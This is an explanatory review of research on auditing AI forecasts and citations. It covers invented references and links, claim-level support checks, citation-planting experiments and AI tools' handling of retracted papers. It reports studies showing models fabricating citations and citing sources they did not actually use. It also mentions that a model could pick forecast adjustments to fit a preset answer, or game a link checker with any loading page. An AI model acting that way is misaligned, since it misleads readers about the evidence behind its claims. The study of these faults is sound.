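One question was whether Apple's shares would close above $300 on 19 May 2026. AuditForecast found an overnight price of $296.71, so the shares had to rise by about 1.1%. It assumed that daily price changes follow a bell curve with no trend and a standard deviation of 1.53%, which gave a 23.6% chance of a large enough rise. It then made three adjustments:

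| Step | Value | Odds so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base probability | 23.6% | 0.308 |
| Weak overnight index futures | × 0.85 | 0.262 |
| Repeated failure to hold above $300 | × 0.78 | 0.204 |
| Good earnings and a share buyback | × 1.12 | 0.229 |

Odds of 0.229 give a 19% chance that Apple would close above $300. Three deep research agents, which discussed similar evidence in prose, had answered 75%, 45% and 43%. Apple did not close above $300.

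The method also did well over many questions. On 562 Polymarket questions, GPT-5.4 had a Brier score of 0.1225 with AuditForecast and 0.1342 as an ordinary search agent, while the market price scored 0.1494. On 220 questions from Kalshi, another prediction market, the corresponding scores were 0.0870, 0.1028 and 0.1060. The lead over the market is less certain than it would be with the same number of unrelated questions, because about two-thirds of the Polymarket questions asked whether something like a share price would pass a threshold, and such prices often move together. On Kalshi, the two smaller models that Cao and colleagues tested did slightly worse than the market.

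A recorded calculation doesn't show that its inputs are true. One of the deep research agents found an unconfirmed price of $299.85 for the same Apple question. If AuditForecast had used that figure and kept everything else the same, it would have forecast 41% instead of 19%, and every step would still have been arithmetically correct.

The record does make some problems much easier to find. In a forecast of a baseball game between the Seattle Mariners and the St. Louis Cardinals, AuditForecast listed the teams' win rates as 0.423 and 0.583. The formula it cites turns these into a 34% chance for Seattle, but the recorded base probability is 47%. AuditForecast reported moving both rates towards 0.500 because the season had just begun, but didn't record how far. To get 47%, it must have moved them about four-fifths of the way. Without that adjustment, the final forecast would have been 43%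 instead of 56%, so an unrecorded choice made Seattle the favourite, and Seattle won. Readers can discover this only because the report includes the win rates and the formula.

The multipliers are harder to check because they are the model's own estimates. The model could even generate a forecast first and then choose multipliers that lead to it. Cao and colleagues had a language model search for what happened after each of a set of share-price forecasts and use the results to judge the multipliers. It rated 73% as pointing in the right direction and 66% as reasonable in size, with overstatement much more common than understatement.

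But that audit compares each factor with later events, so it can miss a false report that points in the right direction. If AuditForecast had invented the weak index futures and Apple's shares then fell with the market, the factor would probably have counted as correct. Someone would have to look up the futures prices to catch the invention. The report's format makes this harder because it has a free-text field for evidence but no field for a web address. The only reference for the $296.71 share price on which the Apple forecast depends is "Yahoo 1:08 a.m. EDT".

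## Citations that do not exist, do not support the claim or were not used

Literature summaries usually give fuller citations than the Apple forecast did, with a title, authors and a link, but these can be wrong too. A reader has to check whether the source exists, whether it supports the sentence and whether the system used it to write the sentence. The third check is the hardest because the finished text doesn't show which sources the system used.

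### Looking up a reference

To check whether a source exists, a program takes the title from the reference list and searches for it in catalogues of published research, such as Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. Titles rarely match letter for letter, so the program measures how similar they are. A common formula is

similarity = 1 − d / (length of the longer title)

Here d is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one title into the other. If a reference list gives *Proper Calibeating* as "Proper Calibrating", d is 1 and the title has 18 characters, so the similarity is 1 − 1/18, or 0.94. A program that requires a similarity of at least 0.9 would accept this reference, but it should find no match that close for an invented title.

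Unfortunately, many real references also fail. Software that reads a PDF may run words together or cut a title short, and the catalogues leave out many technical reports and web pages. İlter (2026), in *The 17% Gap*, checked 5,514 references in 50 survey papers about AI and could not match 939 of them, or 17%. İlter attributed 737 of the 939 to faulty text extraction, and only 48, or 0.9% of all the references, resembled nothing in the catalogues. Even this division is rough. A title that was 25% to 50% similar to a real one counted as a damaged reference, although an invented title can reach 25% by chance. İlter has since retitled the paper *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*

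Ready-made checking tools have the same weakness. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tried five of them on 104 references that they had verified by hand:

| Tool | Bad references caught, of 33 | Real references wrongly flagged, of 71 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
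| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The references came from only three documents, and some of the bad ones were real works with wrong details. But the false alarms matter for anyone who wants to automate the check. If a paper has 50 references and one is invented, RefChecker would probably catch it, but at the rate in the table it would also flag about 25 real ones.

### Invented references in published papers

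Maxim Topaz and colleagues reduced these false alarms by starting from the identifiers in reference lists. They published their audit as a letter in The Lancet in May 2026, and CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method. The researchers took 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research. For each reference with an identifier, they looked up the matching record and compared its title with the one in the reference list. If the titles differed and the reference remained after several filters, they searched for the cited paper in four databases. They classified the reference as an error if the paper turned up under another identifier, and as fabricated if it turned up nowhere.

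Comparing the cited title with the title of the article the identifier leads to is essential, because a working identifier is weak evidence that the cited article exists. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* reports that GPT-4o gave DOIs, the standard identifiers for journal articles, for 33 citations it had invented. Of these DOIs, 21 led to real articles on unrelated subjects.

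Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, out of 97.1 million references checked. The share of affected papers rose about tenfold in three years:

| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference |
| --- | --- |
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

The system's precision was 91%, so about 360 of the 4,046 references were probably real. Practical Neurology points out that the researchers didn't estimate recall, so nobody knows how many fabricated references the system missed. They also left out about 28 million references without a usable identifier, which would have included any invented reference that lacked one. The audit also can't show who or what invented the references. The sharpest rise began in mid-2024, about when papers written with ChatGPT's help would have started to appear, but the researchers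 also found signs of paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts. At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to an announcement by the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the researchers works.

A second audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gives a much higher figure. They searched for the titles of 111 million references from PubMed Central and three collections of preprints (papers posted before peer review). They treated the share of unmatched titles before ChatGPT as their method's normal error rate and attributed only the later excess to language models. In August 2025, the excess was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central and 1.91% in SSRN, a collection of mostly social-science papers. They estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, but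 they did not try to identify which ones were invented.

The two audits give very different rates of invented references, even for the same archive. Zhao and colleagues' PubMed Central papers have about 51 references each, so an excess of 0.27% means roughly 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers. Topaz and colleagues found 51 per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025. Their stricter method probably misses many fabrications, while Zhao and colleagues' looser one probably counts some real references whose titles are missing from the catalogues. Both audits show a steep rise, which is better established than the rate itself.

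The loose method depends on the normal error rate staying the same. If authors began citing more obscure reports after 2022, that would look like fabrication. Zhao and colleagues did find more unmatched references in fields where abstracts show more signs of AI writing, with a correlation of 0.44, which supports the method. But the method can also miss invented references, because it accepts a title if Google Scholar shows several papers citing it, and an invented title meets that test once enough authors have copied it.

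Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, avoided this problem by checking candidates by hand. They took all 17,842 papers from six conferences in 2024 and 2025 run by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) and its branches, and their program flagged 2,950 papers with at least one unmatched reference. The researchers then looked for the references themselves and confirmed an invented one in only 295 papers. How often the program was right depended on how many references it had flagged:

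| Flagged references in the paper | Papers | Papers with a confirmed invention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2,256 | 5% |
| 2 | 526 | 14% |
| 3 | 91 | 41% |
| 4 | 28 | 61% |
| 5 or more | 49 | 86% |

The hand check also reveals a much steeper relative rise. The program flagged 14.3% of papers in 2024 and 18.1% in 2025, while the confirmed cases rose from 20 papers (0.28%) to 275 (2.59%). Subtracting the 2024 rate of flagged papers from the 2025 rate, as Zhao and colleagues do, would give an increase of 3.8 percentage points, compared with the 2.3 points that Sakai and colleagues confirmed. This baseline method may therefore overstate the problem somewhat, although Sakai and colleagues gave authors the benefit of the doubt and regard their count as a minimum.

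*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a smaller audit of computing-education papers, had a similar proportion of false alarms. It confirmed that 30 of 464 suspicious references were invented.

### Invented references in AI output

These audits greatly understate how often language models invent references, because authors and editors remove some before publication. *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* combines six early studies in which 51% of 732 citations were fabricated. In the later experiment, GPT-4o invented 35 of 176 citations, or 20%. The rate was 6% for major depression, 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder, so the average may not apply to a particular user's topic.

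Systems that search the web should do better still, since they can copy the address of a page they have just opened. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the links that ten such systems gave as citations. When a link was dead, they searched the Wayback Machine, a web archive, for old copies of the page. An archived copy showed that the page had once existed. If there was none, they concluded that the system had probably invented the address.

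By this test, between 3.0% and 13.3% of the links had never existed. The rate was 10.7% for the two deep research agents and 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary web search. But nearly three-quarters of the agents' links came from Google's agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the 13.3% rate. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than the average search model's, so the results don't show that deep research itself leads to more invented links. Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, but some of the pages they counted as invented may have been real, because the archive is incomplete.

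These systems date from 2025, and this fault is easy to reduce. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that tests links and let them correct their own answers. Broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program couldn't determine whether 10% to 20% of the links worked, usually because a site blocked it or required payment. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, ran the program but kept proposing links it had already rejected.

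A model could pass this test by replacing a dead link with any page that loads. Someone still has to read the page.

### Checking each claim against its source

The sources cited in a long report will support some of its sentences and not others, so evaluators split the report into separate claims and compare each one with the text of the sources. They would split a sentence saying that inflation is 2.1% and that most economists expect a cut into two claims, because a source may support only one of them.

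Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) applied this method to nine public search and research systems in *DeepTRACE*. They asked each system 303 questions, of which 168 concerned public debates, such as whether alternative energy can replace fossil fuels, and 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. A language model split the answers into statements and marked those relevant to the question. Another program downloaded the text of every listed source. An LLM judge then decided whether each source supported each statement, making about 80,000 decisions in total.

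The results form two grids. Let Cᵢⱼ be 1 if statement i cites source j, and let Fᵢⱼ be 1 if source j supports statement i. Otherwise each is 0. Then

Citation accuracy = Σ CᵢⱼFᵢⱼ / Σ Cᵢⱼ

Citation thoroughness = Σ CᵢⱼFᵢⱼ / Σ Fᵢⱼ

Accuracy is the share of citations that point to a supporting source. Thoroughness is the share of all supporting links that the system cited. A third measure is the share of relevant statements that no listed source supports.

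Suppose the central-bank forecaster makes four claims, all of them relevant:

| Claim | Source it cites | Sources that support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The governor called a cut likely | Agency report | Agency report, newspaper |
| April inflation was 2.1% | Statistics release | Statistics release |
| 14 of 16 economists expect a cut | Statistics release | Newspaper |
| Rates usually stay the same | None | None |

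Two of the three citations are correct, so citation accuracy is 67%. The forecaster cited two of the four supporting links, so thoroughness is 50%. One claim in four is unsupported. The claim about the economists counts as supported because the newspaper is on the list, but a reader who follows the claim's citation will find nothing about economists.

Venkit and colleagues ran their test in August 2025, with these results for the deep research systems and for GPT-5 with ordinary web search:

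| System | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 deep research | 12.5% | 79.1% | 87.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 53.6% | 50.3% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5 web search | 58.9% | 31.4% | 17.9% |
| YouChat deep research | 74.6% | 72.3% | 83.5% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% | 13.2% |
| Perplexity deep research | 97.5% | 58.0% | 9.1% |

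Listing many sources did not guarantee that an answer's statements were supported. YouChat listed 57 sources per answer on average but cited only about a third of them, and three-quarters of its relevant statements were unsupported.

Some of these figures are hard to believe. Perplexity's agent averaged about 30 statements per answer, about seven of them relevant. If 97.5% of the relevant statements had no support, the agent made about one supported relevant statement in every six answers. Yet it gave about six citations per answer, and more than half were accurate. For both to be true, nearly all the accurate citations would have to belong to statements the judge had marked as irrelevant, a category meant for remarks such as "That's a great question!" Venkit and colleagues also give Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3% in one place and 40.3% in another.

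Missing text may be part of the explanation. The researchers could not download about 15% of the sources, often because of a paywall, and left them out. A statement that cited only excluded sources would count as unsupported, even if those sources fully supported it.

The judge is another source of error. On 100 examples, its decisions had a correlation of only 0.62 with those of human annotators. When most claims are sound, even a modest rate of false alarms can swamp the result. If a share u of claims is truly unsupported, and a judge catches a share s of those but wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the measured rate is

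u × s + (1 − u) × f

If 10% of claims are unsupported, a judge that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 15% of the others would report a rate of 21.5% (8% + 13.5%), more than twice the true rate. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) also makes the point that the rate reported for a research agent depends on the verifier as well as the agent. The ranking of systems in *DeepTRACE* is probably more reliable than the percentages, and the judge alone is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between GPT-5's agent and Perplexity's.

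Newer work suggests that a misplaced citation is often less serious than it looks. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), a cited page supported most of the claims that had support, but for a substantial share it was not the page attached to the claim. The study also rated how factual the claims were. ChatGPT's claims averaged 3.47 when their own citation supported them, 3.35 when another cited page did and 3.33 when only an uncited search result did. Claims with no support anywhere scored lower. Support was therefore some indication of truth, but among supported claims it made little difference where the support came from.

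A citation can pass a support check even if a journal has withdrawn the source, because the check only compares the claim with the source's text. *DeepTRACE* doesn't test whether sources are reliable, and *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey published in August 2026, found no benchmark that covers the whole chain from the claim to the citation, the passage and the source's reliability.

### Correct citations and faithful ones

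Suppose a system writes that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a page that says so. It may have taken the statement from the page, or it may have produced it from its training and then looked for a page that agreed. The sentence and the citation are the same in both cases. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls both citations correct, because the page supports the statement, but only the first faithful. It defines a faithful citation as one to a document that the model retrieved, that supports the statement and that had a causal effect on it. It calls answering first and finding a source afterwards post-rationalisation.

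Wallat and colleagues tested whether Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to cite its sources, cites passages because it used them. If it does, copying a few words of the answer into another passage shouldn't change what it cites. The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was random, in 57% when it was relevant but the model had not cited it before, and in 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. Wallat and colleagues did not measure how often the model would have cited those passages without the added words.

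*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test with that comparison. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model, was given a question and five passages and had to end every sentence of its answer with exactly one citation. For each cited sentence, a program picked the four consecutive words with the most characters and added them to the end of a passage the sentence did not cite. The model then answered again, and the program checked whether the matching sentence now cited the altered passage.

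In one case, the model had correctly said that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The program added four words, "Heath Ledger plays the", to a plot summary of an episode of a Batman television series. The model gave the same answer but now cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still there.

The citation moved to the altered passage this often on the four sets of questions:

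| Questions | Passage the model had not cited | Passage from a different question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | 14.0% (52 of 371) | 10.8% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% (29 of 319) | 4.4% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% (64 of 433) | 7.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% (25 of 864) | 2.1% |

Khan and Bhuyan put the rate for the first three rows, which use Wikipedia passages, at about one citation in seven. The combined rate for those rows is 12.9%, which is closer to one in eight. The rate is much lower on RAGTruth, whose passages come from other websites, so no single number describes the model.

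### Why 79% to 90% meant nothing

The comparison that Wallat and colleagues lacked is a no-planting control. The researchers run the same test without the four extra words and subtract:

Effect of planting = P(cites the passage, words added) − P(cites the passage, no words added)

The control rate is zero for a passage that the model had not cited, and no new experiment is needed to measure it. Removing the added words restores the original prompt exactly. Because the researchers had set the model to give the same answer to the same prompt every time, it would again leave the passage uncited.

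The control matters most when the words are added to a passage that the answer already cites for a different sentence. The control rate is then 100%, because the researchers picked the passage on the basis that the model had cited it. If the program counts any citation of that passage, anywhere in the new answer, the raw rate is between 79% and 90%, which would look like overwhelming evidence of post-rationalisation without the control. Subtracting the control rate gives an effect between −10 and −21 points. A rate that starts at 100% can only fall when the answer changes, so the negative effect doesn't show that the added words made the model less likely to cite the passage.

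A stricter count, which looks only at the sentence the words came from, gives a real effect of 11 to 20 points in this version, so the problem remains even with the control. But the control casts doubt on the 55% that Wallat and colleagues found for passages already cited elsewhere, because some of those citations may have been there from the start. This doubt applies less to their 57%. It is unclear why Command R+ moved its citations so much more often than Qwen.

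Khan and Bhuyan's main result has a related weakness. Its control rate is zero because the program chose passages that the model hadn't cited, so any disturbance can only raise it. The experiment didn't test whether adding four unrelated words would also have moved some citations. Such an effect is unlikely to explain the whole result, given the right-hand column of the table, which covers passages from a different question. A model has little reason to cite these passages. It did so in only 0.2% of cases without added words, but in 2% to 11% with the copied words.

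The moved citations can also be read more charitably, because the prompt told the model to answer from the passages and the altered passage now contained the words of its answer. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this but did not check cases by hand to see how often it applies. This reading seems too generous in the Batman example, because a reader can't tell which film Ledger was in from four words that break off mid-sentence.

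A study of a model's internal workings may explain why copied words have this effect. van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, gave Llama-3.1-8B the same question with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one. They copied activations from one run to the other to find which ones made the model start a citation. The decision depended heavily on whether a name in the question also appeared in the document. In one test, strengthening the parts of the model involved restored more than 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on whether the answers were right. This suggests that, at least for short factual questions, the model may choose its citation by a process partly separate from the one that produces the answer.

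### Rewarding correct answers

Developers now train search agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and gets a reward when its final answer matches a reference answer. This training might teach a model to rely on its sources and so cite them more faithfully. Khan and Bhuyan tested three agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model.

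Search-R1 and ReSearch differed from the original model by between −1.6 and +4.3 percentage points on the four sets of questions, and none of these differences was statistically significant. R-Search moved its citations more often than the original model on all four sets, and the difference was statistically significant on RAGTruth (3.0 points, 95% interval 1.2 to 4.8). This is expected, since the reward doesn't depend on which passage the agent cites.

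The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about seven percentage points. On Natural Questions, where the original rate was 14.0%, this means training probably did not halve the problem, but the experiment could have missed a reduction of a quarter. The setup was also unfamiliar to the agents, because their developers had trained them to search repeatedly and here they got five fixed passages and could not search. The result is good evidence that rewarding correct answers doesn't automatically fix citations, but the experiment didn't test what happens when an agent chooses its own sources.

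### Separating memory from reading

The planting test shows that a citation can follow the wording of a passage, but not where the answer came from. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested the source of the answer more directly by changing a fact. If a model had answered "1982" and the passages contained that date, the researchers replaced every instance with a false date and asked again. The model had relied on the passages if it now gave the false date, and on memory if it still answered 1982.

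Across six open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of answers came from the model's memory rather than the passages. In the Qwen family, the rate generally rose with size, from 1.2% for a model with 0.5 billion parameters to 13.3% for one with 14 billion, probably because larger models remember more. In the four largest models, between 89% and 100% of the answers from memory still included a citation, about the same share as for answers from the passages.

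The rate depends on how believable the false date is. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it was 4.6% when the researchers moved dates by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. A model may read a passage but reject its absurd date in favor of the one it learned in training. The largest Qwen model gave a better response in about a quarter of all cases, reporting the passage's date, giving the correct one and pointing out that the source seemed to be wrong.

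Tests of this kind have a deeper problem. In ordinary use, the passage and the model's memory usually agree, and either would be enough to produce the answer. Changing the passage shows what the model relies on when the two conflict, which may not be what it relies on when they agree. Abbas and colleagues make a similar point about the best of the ten detection methods they compared, which they say measures what the model knew rather than what it used.

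They also report that an automatic support checker couldn't distinguish answers from memory from answers based on the passages. They attribute this to models citing passages that agree with what they answered from memory. That is a good reason to expect support checks to fail on unaltered text, where the cited page does agree, but it doesn't explain the failure in their experiment, because they had removed the true date from every passage. For the 7-billion-parameter model, none of the 35 passages cited for answers from memory contained the date in the answer, while 96.5% of those cited for the other answers did. Searching for the date would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The checker missed a plain contradiction, so it failed to test support as well as use.

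### Whether an unused citation harms the reader

If a source exists and supports a claim, readers can check the claim against it even if the system did not use the source to produce it. For example, a reader can confirm who played the Joker by opening the article about Heath Ledger. People also often write down something they know and look up a reference afterwards, so it may seem unimportant whether the system used the source it cites.

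The case is different when sources disagree. Suppose ten studies test whether a treatment works. Each has an 80% chance of finding that it works if it does and a 20% chance if it doesn't, independently of the others. A reader starts at even odds. If the system picked one study without knowing its result and reports that it found the treatment works, the odds become 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1, so the reader should be 80% confident that the treatment works.

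Now suppose the system has already decided that the treatment works and searches the ten studies for one that agrees. If the claim is true, the system is almost certain to find one. If the claim is false, it still finds one with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The odds therefore rise only to about 1.12 to 1, and the reader should be 53% confident in the claim. The citation is real and accurate in both cases, so the reader cannot tell them apart from the page.

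The harm comes from choosing a source because it agrees with the conclusion. A system that read all ten studies and cited only the favourable one would mislead the reader just as badly, even though it had used its source. An unused citation is therefore mainly a warning that this kind of selection may have happened. A reader who opens the cited study and finds a large, careful trial can still learn a lot from it. The readers most at risk are those who count the citations without opening them, or who assume one supporting study is typical of the rest.

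If a journal withdraws a paper that a summary cites, the reader also needs to know whether the system used the paper to reach its conclusion. If it did, the conclusion should be rechecked. Even if the system relied on memory instead, it may have learned the conclusion from the same paper during training, and deleting the citation would then leave the error in place.

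## Retracted papers cited as sound evidence

A retracted paper can pass all three citation checks, because it exists, it still contains the finding that a summary attributes to it, and the system may have used it. The retraction isn't recorded in the paper itself, so someone has to look it up to discover the problem.

Research on AI and retracted papers covers four tasks: saying whether a paper has been retracted when asked, warning about the retraction unprompted, leaving the paper out of a summary, and judging whether its claims are true. A system that does well at one may do badly at the others.

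### Where the status appears and how it gets lost

The first place to check whether a paper has been retracted is the journal's website. Some journals replace the article with a retraction notice and keep its DOI, while others publish the notice separately with its own DOI (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues, 2025, *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*). A program that reads only the original document may therefore miss the notice. PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, also labels retracted papers. MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* describes a breast cancer paper, retracted in May 2025, that both the publisher and PubMed marked correctly.

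Retraction Watch, an organisation that tracks retractions, maintains a database by hand, and Crossref distributes it. According to *Retracted, but still cited* (Thornhill, 2026), the September 2026 version lists 66,764 retractions, 3,713 expressions of concern, 1,509 corrections and 160 reinstatements. A program that treated every entry as a retraction would wrongly flag 2,471 papers, including a much-cited 2020 paper on a COVID-19 test that its journal corrected but never retracted.

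A paper's retracted status can get lost in several ways. MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) explains that authors post copies of their papers on preprint servers and other websites, and a later retraction notice may never be added to those copies. Publishers label retractions differently, and many academic search tools don't check a live list of them. A model's training data also can't include retractions issued after the data was collected. Users cause the problem too when they upload a PDF saved before the retraction. The librarian Aaron Tay, in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, calls such files a blind spot. A tool that answers only from the uploaded file can't detect that the paper was later retracted.

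### Asking a model directly

Models often can't identify a paper as retracted, even when the retraction came well before their training data ended. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested three open models without web access on 161 papers that journals had retracted before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. These were among the most widely discussed retractions online, so the training data was unusually likely to mention them. Thelwall gave each model a paper's title and abstract and asked whether the paper had been retracted.

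| Model | Retractions reported, of 161 | Retractions missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT OSS 120B | 29 | 82% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25 | 84% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 19 | 88% |

The correct answers were not lucky guesses. All three models identified the same 14 retracted papers, and guessing would produce about one such agreement in every two tests of this size. But all three also missed the same 125, so combining their answers would have caught only 36 of the 161 retracted papers.

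The models often gave wrong reasons for right answers. Gemma correctly reported that a superconductivity paper had been retracted but attributed the retraction to fabricated data, whereas the official notice cited problems with the origin of the materials, the measurements and the data processing. When a model answered that a paper had not been retracted, it often explained that the title and abstract did not mention a retraction. The models may have been searching the supplied text instead of using what they had learned in training, so a different prompt might have produced better answers.

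The models couldn't have worked out the answer from the quality of the research either. In a follow-up test, Thelwall gave them full articles from eight journals and asked whether each contained clear errors in its methods. Gemma reported errors in 97% to 100% of the articles, depending on the journal, and GPT OSS in 58% to 95%. A model that reports serious errors in nearly every published paper can't identify the few that a journal should retract.

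Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes an earlier experiment in which Konradin Metze and colleagues tested 21 chatbots on 132 references. The list contained 50 retracted papers by the German researcher Joachim Boldt, 50 of his papers that remain valid and 32 papers by other authors called J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Joachim Boldt's valid papers, compared with about 4.5% of his namesakes' papers. The difference suggests that the chatbots were partly judging papers by their author's reputation.

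Three months later, the researchers repeated the test with seven of the chatbots. Some now described papers as "worth double-checking" instead of classifying them, which left the checking to the user.

### Why 99.5% accuracy is possible

Thelwall's models made very few false accusations, and because retractions are rare, this is enough to produce an excellent accuracy score. He also tested them on 34,070 papers that no journal had retracted. Suppose a single model missed 132 of the 161 retracted papers, as GPT OSS did, and wrongly flagged 28 of the others. It would make 160 errors on 34,231 papers:

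| | Retracted papers missed | Valid papers flagged | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model in this example | 132 | 28 | 99.53% |
| Always answering "not retracted" | 161 | 0 | 99.53% |

The model's accuracy is 99.53%, but a program that always answered "not retracted" would make only one more error and get the same score after rounding.

This is an illustration, not the measured accuracy of any model. The 132 misses are GPT OSS's alone, while the 28 false flags come from all three models together. Many answers were also missing. Thelwall counts only 48,831, but there would have been about 102,000 if every model had answered for every valid paper.

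Retractions are even rarer in ordinary use than in this example. The researcher Anton Sokolov says in Daily Baltic's *Paper mills may influence what AI systems tell users* (2026) that about two papers per 1,000 are now retracted each year. At that rate, a random sample of 10,000 papers would contain 20 retracted ones. A model that catches 18% of them would miss about 16, and at the pooled rate of 28 false flags per 48,831 answers, it would wrongly flag about six valid papers. Its accuracy would be 99.78%, slightly worse than the 99.80% for a program that never flags anything.

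Reporting the two error rates separately gives a clearer picture. The model in the table catches 18% of retracted papers and clears 99.9% of valid ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of these two figures, is 59%, while always answering "not retracted" gets 50%. Accuracy is also more informative when more of the tested papers are retracted. In Metze's list, 38% of the references were retracted. A chatbot that found half of them and wrongly flagged valid papers at the average rates would have an accuracy of about 73%.

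A score for citations can have the same weakness. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, proposes this one for systems that do scientific research:

Retraction score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (all citations that support a claim)

Chauhan estimates that a system citing broadly from the literature would often score about 0.998 even if it didn't screen out retracted papers. The score is more informative on topics where retractions are common, such as fields with a history of fraud. Even there, every citation counts equally, so a summary with 40 supporting citations, one of them to a retracted trial, scores 0.975 even if its main conclusion depends on that trial. A summary without citations gets a perfect score because Chauhan sets the denominator to at least 1.

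### Warning the reader unprompted

People who ask for a summary of the evidence rarely ask whether each paper is still valid, so an unprompted warning matters more to them than a correct answer to a direct question. Thelwall and colleagues indirectly tested whether GPT-4o mini would give such warnings by asking it to assess the quality of 217 papers. Most were retracted, and the rest had corrections, expressions of concern or public criticism. The researchers submitted each title and abstract 30 times, and the model graded the paper from 1 to 4 using the criteria of Britain's national research assessment.

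None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction, a correction or an ethical problem. The average grade was 3 ("internationally excellent") or higher for 73% of the papers. The training cutoff explains little of this, because the retraction, correction or first criticism came after it for only 14 of the 217 papers.

The researchers had also mistakenly submitted two papers with a retraction notice in place of the abstract. These averaged 1.01 and 1.13, close to the lowest possible grade. In Thelwall's 2026 test, three of the supposedly valid papers had "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles. When the models processed the full text of these papers, their output mentioned the retraction in eight of nine cases. Five papers are too few for a firm conclusion, but they suggest that models respond to a retraction when the text they are given mentions it.

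*AI misuse of retracted literature* (Yao, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4o, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 on 93 retracted papers about stem cells. Each question described a paper's conclusion and asked which study had reached it. ChatGPT based 74 of its answers on retracted papers and mentioned the retraction in 46 or 47 of them (the study gives both numbers). Grok based 69 answers on retracted papers (53 according to one passage) and mentioned the retraction in 32. ChatGPT did better than Grok but still gave no warning in more than a third of the answers that used a retracted paper.

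These questions practically required the models to find the retracted paper, so the results don't show how often one would appear in an answer to a broader question. The researchers also found the papers by searching PubMed for titles containing "retracted" or "retraction". Retractions with less obvious labels may be harder for a model to notice.

### Leaving the paper out

DeepSeek used one of the 93 retracted papers, the best result by that count alone, but only because it rarely found a real paper of any kind. It invented references in 82 of its answers and for all 20 questions about valid papers.

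A larger comparison has a milder version of this problem. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, May 2026) tested nine free tools between June and September 2025. The researchers chose the ten most-cited retracted papers and five retracted shortly before the test. For each paper, they asked the tools for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, then asked whether it had been retracted and why. They asked every question twice.

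| Tool | All five answers correct, of 15 papers | Paper in overview or list without warning, of 15 | Rating changed on repeat, of 75 questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 17 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 19 |

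The last three tools are designed for research, yet none of them handled any paper correctly throughout. The researchers suggest that such tools rely on databases that aren't updated often enough, but the experiment didn't test this.

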